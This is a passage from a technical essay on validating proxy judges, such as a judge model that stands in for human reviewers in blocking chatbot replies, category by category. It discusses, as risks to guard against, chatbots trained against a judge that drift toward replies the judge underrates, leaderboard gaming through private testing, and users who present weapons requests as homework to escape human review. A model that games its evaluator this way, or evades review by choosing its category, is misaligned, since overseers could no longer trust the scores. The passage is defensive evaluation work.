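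Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in few comparisons. They disclose this, and much of their evidence comes from public records that others can check. But as with the emissions data, there is no version of the Arena without private testing to compare with, so the records are stronger evidence of what companies did than of how much it changed the ranking.

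The effect on the ranking probably varies by type of prompt. In casual conversation, a company can easily win votes with a friendlier tone or neater formatting. Voters who check the answer to a mathematics problem are harder to fool, so winning more votes there should more often require a better model. If voters do not check, mathematics would be as easy to game as conversation. The overall score combines votes from all these prompts, so a company can raise it by improving only where improvement is easiest.

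## A procedure for validating a proxy in each category

The steps below apply to any proxy that can be compared with its target on at least a few hundred cases. Suppose an AI developer wants to use a judge model instead of human reviewers to decide which chatbot replies to block. The judge (the proxy) and the reviewers (the target) both rate a reply's severity from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to block replies with an expected severity of 60 or more.

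### State the decision

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down how it will use the scores, how large an error it can accept, and what it will do instead if the proxy fails. Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a standard that those results meet.

The evidence needed also depends on the decision. To block replies at a cut-off of 60, the developer needs the judge's scores to be accurate near 60. If the developer instead wanted to train a chatbot to get low scores from the judge, labels on existing replies would only establish that the judge's scores and the reviewers' ratings are associated across individual replies. The developer would have to treat each training run as one case and compare the change in the judge's scores with the change in the reviewers' ratings. The developer still has to work out what evidence this decision needs, rather than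 rely on published thresholds such as the trial-level correlations that drug assessors require.

### Fix the categories before seeing results

A category deserves its own check if there is a reason the proxy might behave differently there, or if errors there would do more harm. The developer must also be able to recognise the category when a new reply arrives, which rules out categories such as "replies that the judge misreads".

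Choosing categories after seeing the results makes it easy to find false patterns. Ten yes-or-no facts about a reply, such as whether it contains code, define 20 groups when used one at a time and 180 more when used in pairs. The proxy will look excellent in a few of these 200 groups by luck. The developer can still search for unexpected patterns, but should test any category found this way on new labels.

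### Label the target in every category

Reviewers should rate a random sample from each category without seeing the judge's scores, which might sway them. The precision of a correlation depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the category, so every category needs about the same number of labels. A random sample of 600 drawn from all replies would include only about six from a category that makes up 1% of them.

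A random sample also contains few extreme scores. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of including none from the top 1% of scores, where strict selection or training will push the outputs. The developer should therefore label extra cases at the extremes and near the cut-off.

These extra cases distort the overall figures unless the analyst weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if they double the standard deviation of the proxy scores in the sample, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.76, by the range formula from the theory section. Weighting corrects this but reduces precision somewhat. Suppose 50 of 100 labels come from the top 5% of scores and 50 from the rest. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted overall average is about as precise as an average from 55 random labels.

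Darmon and colleagues describe a case at Meta that shows how much the weights can matter. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts on a messaging service, drawn from a review queue in which flagged content was over-represented. Scams made up 31.9% of these accounts, but the weighted estimate for the whole service was 3.0%. One of three candidate proxies had agreed closely with the experts on the unweighted sample, but after weighting the three caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and the team rejected them all. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data but preserved their relative sizes. The 3.0% estimate is uncertain because the weights varied so much. Weights are more reliable when the evaluator sets the chances of selection in advance than when someone has to infer them later.

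### Estimate the relation and its uncertainty

For each category, the analyst needs the correlation, the slope, and the offset and error rates at the cut-off. The error rates are the share of dangerous replies the judge would pass and the share of acceptable replies it would block.

Correlations have skewed errors, so analysts usually calculate their intervals on Fisher's scale,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

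where the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ random cases. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.90 with 30 cases and 0.72 to 0.86 with 100. Comparing two categories takes more labels than many people expect. If the true correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, the analyst needs about 100 labels in each category for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring rare errors takes even more examples. If the judge misses none of 30 dangerous replies, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 dangerous replies without a miss, and finding that many may take more work than any other part of the validation.

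A few unusual cases can also dominate the result. Provenzano checks for this with an effective number of cases, $(\sum d^2)^2/\sum d^4$, where $d$ is how far each case's proxy value lies from the average. If 99 cases lie one unit from the average and one lies ten units away, the effective number is about 4.

Checking many categories will also produce some high and low correlations by chance. If the true correlation is 0.5 in each of 20 categories, with 30 cases per category, the highest observed correlation will be about 0.72 and the lowest about 0.19. A report could easily present these two categories as the ones where the proxy works best and worst, although it works equally well in both.

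Testing many categories also makes false licences more likely. Suppose the developer licenses the proxy wherever the lower end of the 95% interval is above a required minimum. A category whose true correlation is exactly at the minimum passes about 2.5% of the time, but with 20 such categories there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of categories. With 20 categories, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 from 30 cases widens to between 0.48 and 0.93. Using these wider intervals, the developer will also reject many good proxies, so the correction makes most sense where a false licence would be dangerous.

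### Confirm on fresh data

Retesting the categories that pass on a second sample removes most of those that passed by luck. Suppose the developer keeps every category with an observed correlation above 0.7 in 30 cases. Of 20 categories with a true correlation of 0.5, about one will pass by luck. Requiring a second pass on 30 new cases reduces the expected number of false passes to about 0.05. It also rejects more good proxies, since a category with a true correlation of 0.8 has an 89% chance of passing once but only a 78% chance of passing twice.

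Fresh labels matter most if the developer used the first set to choose a cut-off, a correction or one of several judges. If the developer made those choices beforehand, the first sample was already a fair test and the second mainly adds precision. Labels from a later month are more useful than a random half of the original sample, because they can also reveal changes over time.

### License, correct or refuse

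The developer can now decide whether to accept the proxy in each category. Suppose it requires the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval to be at least 0.6 and the average severity at the cut-off to be within 5 points of 60. The table leaves out the error rates, which would have their own limits.

| Category | Random labels | Correlation (95% interval) | Slope | Average severity at a score of 60 | Decision |
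|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100 | 0.85 (0.78–0.90) | 1.0 | 61 | License |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.83 (0.76–0.88) | 1.0 | 72 | License with a cut-off of 48 |
| Weapons | 100 | 0.25 (0.06–0.43) | 0.3 | 45 | Refuse |
| Privacy | 15 | 0.70 (0.29–0.89) | 0.9 | 58 | Refuse until there are more labels |

The judge orders self-harm replies well but rates them 12 points too low. Since the slope is 1, moving the cut-off to 48 corrects this. No such adjustment would help in the weapons category because, as Darmon and colleagues point out, rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC and rank correlations unchanged. The developer needs a better judge for that category or has to keep the human reviewers. In the privacy category the judge may be good, but 15 labels are too few to establish that.

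A proxy can also be valid for only part of its intended use. One team at Meta had to wait more than 60 days to learn which customers would fail to pay, so it built a model to predict this at once. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, effects on the prediction and on the real outcome had an $R^2$ of 0.82, and the two effects had the same direction in 23 comparisons. But when the team predicted each comparison from the others, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of one measured effect. Meta therefore uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise effect size. The evidence that the proxy gets the direction right is also limited, because 23 out of 27 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 66% to 96%.

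### Partial pooling for small categories

Many categories will never have 100 labels. Partial pooling improves their estimates by moving each one towards the average of all categories, and it moves the least certain estimates furthest. Let $z_k$ be the observed correlation in category $k$ on Fisher's scale, $\bar z$ the average over categories, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true values between categories. The pooled estimate is

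$$\hat z_k = w_k z_k + (1 - w_k)\bar z, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/(n_k - 3)}.$$

The table shows the result for an observed correlation of 0.8 when the average is 0.5 and $\tau^2$ is 0.05. With these values, 95% of the categories have true correlations between about 0.11 and 0.76.

| Cases in the category | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
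| 30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

If every category has $n$ cases, $\tau^2$ is roughly the variance of the observed $z_k$ minus $1/(n-3)$. For example, with 30 cases per category and an observed variance of 0.087, $\tau^2$ is roughly 0.087 − 0.037 = 0.05. If the result is negative, the analyst sets $\tau^2$ to zero and every category gets the average, which would be correct for the 20 identical categories above. Darmon and colleagues use a similar variance to compare countries or periods. They consider it unreliable with fewer than five groups and usually stable with ten or more.

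Pooling reduces the average error over all categories, but it can hide the category where the judge does worst. For example, it raises an observed correlation of 0.1 from 10 cases to 0.41. If that category is weapons, the developer should not approve the judge for it because the judge does well on harassment and spam. The pooled estimate's 95% interval, about 0.06 to 0.67, is a better basis for the decision than the 0.41. Pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance sets a category apart. If the judge learned mostly from English text, it makes more sense to pool Hindi replies with those in other languages that were less common in its training than with English ones.

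Another option is to merge small categories before seeing the results. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of splitting too finely. One design divided 100 labels among 40 groups, 30 of which received only two labels each. Halving the number of score ranges in each task category gave a more accurate overall average.

### Prediction-powered inference

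A proxy that is too poor for decisions about single cases may still help to estimate an average, such as the share of harmful replies in a category. Prediction-powered inference combines proxy scores for a large set of cases with target labels for a small random sample. If $\bar T_n$ and $\bar P_n$ are the average target and proxy in the labelled sample and $\bar P_N$ is the average proxy in the large set, the estimate is

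$$\hat\theta = \bar T_n + \lambda(\bar P_N - \bar P_n).$$

For example, suppose a judge flags 8% of 100,000 replies. In a labelled sample of 400, it flags 7% and the reviewers find 5% harmful. The sample seems to contain slightly too few harmful replies, so the estimate should be a little above 5%. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 6%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 5.5%. Both estimates use the reviewers' labels to correct for the judge's over-flagging.

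The original method fixed $\lambda$ at 1. *PPI++* (2023) made it adjustable, so that a useless proxy can get a weight of 0. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight and the resulting variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(P,T)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(P)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{n}\left(1 - r^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

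When proxy scores are plentiful, using them multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the target. Each label is then worth about 5.3 labels used without the proxy if the correlation is 0.9, 1.33 if it is 0.5, and only 1.01 if it is 0.1. With 100 labels and only 1,000 proxy scores, the 5.3 drops to 3.8.

For yes-or-no labels, the correlation depends heavily on how common "yes" is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the replies are harmful, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.85 with the reviewers, and each reviewer label is worth 3.6 labels used without the judge. If 1% are harmful, the correlation falls to 0.36 and each label is worth only 1.15, although the judge's error rates are the same.

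In that second category, the original method would give an estimate with almost five times the variance of one from the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that with $\lambda = 1$ the method has lower variance than the labels alone only if $\operatorname{Var}(P) < 2\operatorname{Cov}(P,T)$, and here $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ is 0.055 and $2\operatorname{Cov}(P,T)$ is 0.017. The weight should therefore be set separately for each category. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) did this for ten ranges of an automatic rater's scores in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. In a test on document summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the automatic scores gave an average about as precise as 600 human ratings would have given alone.

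With few labels, the weight is uncertain. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the adjustable method improves on the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.1 needs more than 102 labels before it helps. The usual confidence interval is always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, it contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend estimating the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. This raises the correlation needed with 20 labels to 0.35, but brings the interval's actual coverage closer to its stated level.

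The method also needs labels that represent the whole set, or weights that correct for labels that don't. It gave a prevalence of 10.7% when applied to the unweighted scam labels at Meta, more than three times the weighted estimate.

Sometimes the uncorrected proxy average is the best estimate. Darmon and colleagues prove that, with $\lambda = 1$, the correction reduces the squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between target and proxy and $n$ is the number of labels. With $\sigma = 20$ points and 100 labels, this threshold is 2 points. But the bias estimated from those labels also has a standard error of 2 points, so it cannot reliably show whether the true bias exceeds the threshold. Correcting is safer where an unnoticed bias would be harmful.

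### Dividing the labelling budget

The best division of labels depends on what they are for. Comparing correlations calls for equal numbers in each category, as explained above. Estimating one average over all categories calls for more labels where they remove more uncertainty. If category $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of all cases, its share of the labels should be proportional to

$$w_k\,\sigma_k,$$

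where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the target in that category. If the analyst also uses prediction-powered inference, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of what the proxy leaves unexplained, $T - \lambda_k P$.

The three equally common categories in the theory section had correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so their unexplained standard deviations, $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, are 0.44, 0.60 and 0.99. Dividing 600 labels in proportion to these gives the categories about 129, 177 and 294 labels, so the one with the weakest proxy gets nearly half. The variance of the overall average is only 11% lower than with 200 labels each.

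The formula needs standard deviations that are unknown before labelling. Liu and colleagues found it risky to guess them from the judge's confidence. They tested this on 19 question-answering systems, dividing each system's answers into ten groups by score. Compared with allocating labels in proportion to group size, it lowered the squared error by up to 49.5% for 13 systems and raised it by up to 71.7% for the other six. In the worst case, the judge rated the top group's answers as almost certainly right, so the formula cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

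They recommend starting with a simpler method. The evaluator groups the cases by proxy score, labels cases from each group in proportion to its size, and weights the group averages by size. On three sets of human preference data, this lowered the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. After that, even the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference would have removed only another 1% to 5%, because both methods use the same information in the scores.

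A small pilot can provide better estimates of the standard deviations. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to adjust the division cautiously, the error fell for 17 of the 19 systems but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The pilot results also influenced which cases people labelled next, so the ordinary 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

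For the judge model, a sensible plan would start with labels for 100 randomly chosen replies in every category. The developer could then use the remaining labels on replies with extreme scores, replies near the cut-off, and categories where mistakes are most serious. Replies about weapons may be too rare to affect the overall average much, but the developer still has to know whether the judge works on them.

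### Wrong and gamed category labels

So far we have assumed that every reply is in its correct category. In practice, a classifier or a hurried person assigns the categories and makes mistakes. Suppose the true correlations in two categories are 0.9 and 0.1, and 20% of the replies filed under each belong to the other. If the two categories have the same means and standard deviations, the observed correlations are 0.74 and 0.26, so the proxy looks more consistent across categories than it is. If the means also differ, the mistakes can raise or lower the observed correlations.

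The validation should assign categories by the same method as the finished system. The results then describe the replies that the system will treat as harassment, which are the ones that matter for the decision. The results hold only while the classifier makes the same mix of mistakes, so a new classifier requires a new validation.

This check is likely to miss rare mistakes. Suppose the classifier puts 50 of 1,000 weapons replies among 20,000 harassment replies, for which the developer has approved the judge. A random sample of 100 from the harassment category has a 78% chance of containing none of them. The developer should instead collect known weapons replies and check where the classifier puts them. If a reply could plausibly belong to either category, the developer should apply the stricter treatment.

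People may also choose the category on purpose. For example, a user who wants help with a weapon can present the request as chemistry homework. If the developer uses the judge for homework and human reviewers for weapons, the user avoids human review. Validating each category separately can therefore create a new incentive to disguise requests if it leads the developer to treat categories differently.

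People will tend to switch categories when the benefit outweighs the effort. The developer can make switching take more effort by basing categories on things that are difficult to change, such as what the reply would enable someone to do, rather than on how the user describes the request. It can reduce the benefit by treating cases near the boundary alike. If the share of cases in the more lenient category rises suddenly soon after people learn the rule, people may be switching. Someone has to examine a sample of these cases to find out whether they belong there.

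### When to validate again

A licence describes the conditions under which the developer collected the labels. The developer should measure the target again after any of these changes:

- The judge changes, even through a routine update.
- The chatbot changes, or people begin to use it for new tasks.
- The reviewers get new instructions, so that the target itself has changed.
- A team starts to train or select models by the judge's scores.
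- Outsiders learn how the scores work and can gain from a good one.

Changes can also go unnoticed, so reviewers should regularly label a small random sample. Between samples, the developer can watch the distribution of proxy scores in each category, which takes no labels. If the share of scores above 60 suddenly halves, something has changed, though only labels can show whether the replies improved. Darmon and colleagues report that established teams at Meta rerun their checks on each new version of a proxy, and advise keeping the data systems from the first validation because combining proxy and target records was often harder than the analysis.

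Detecting a change in the offset takes fewer labels than detecting a change in the correlation. If a proxy's correlation with its target is 0.8, the developer needs about 100 labels from before the change and 100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.6. The developer needs only about 23 from each period to have the same chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the average target at a given score. Regular monitoring should therefore start with the offset.

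A team that has trained a chatbot against the judge must collect the new labels on the trained chatbot's replies. Training favours replies that the judge underrates, and these may have been rare or absent in the original sample, so relabelling old replies would not reveal the problem.

Suppose training lowers the judge's average severity score from 30 to 20. Reviewers rate 100 random replies from before training and 100 from after, and their average falls from 30 to 28. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for the real improvement runs from −3.5 to 7.5 points. That interval is too wide to show whether the replies improved, but it excludes the 10-point improvement in the judge's scores.

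The individual cases in some of the target measurements should be hidden from both the chatbot's developers and outside users. Once a team trains on the labelled replies or uses them to choose between versions, good results on those replies no longer show that the chatbot does well on others. Even without training, picking the best of many versions inflates the chosen version's score, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena.

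Outsiders can't check hidden cases for mistakes, and the audits of programming benchmarks showed how common mistakes can be. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and the kinds of case in advance, have a separate team hold the cases and limit how often it reports results, and then publish each set when a new one replaces it.
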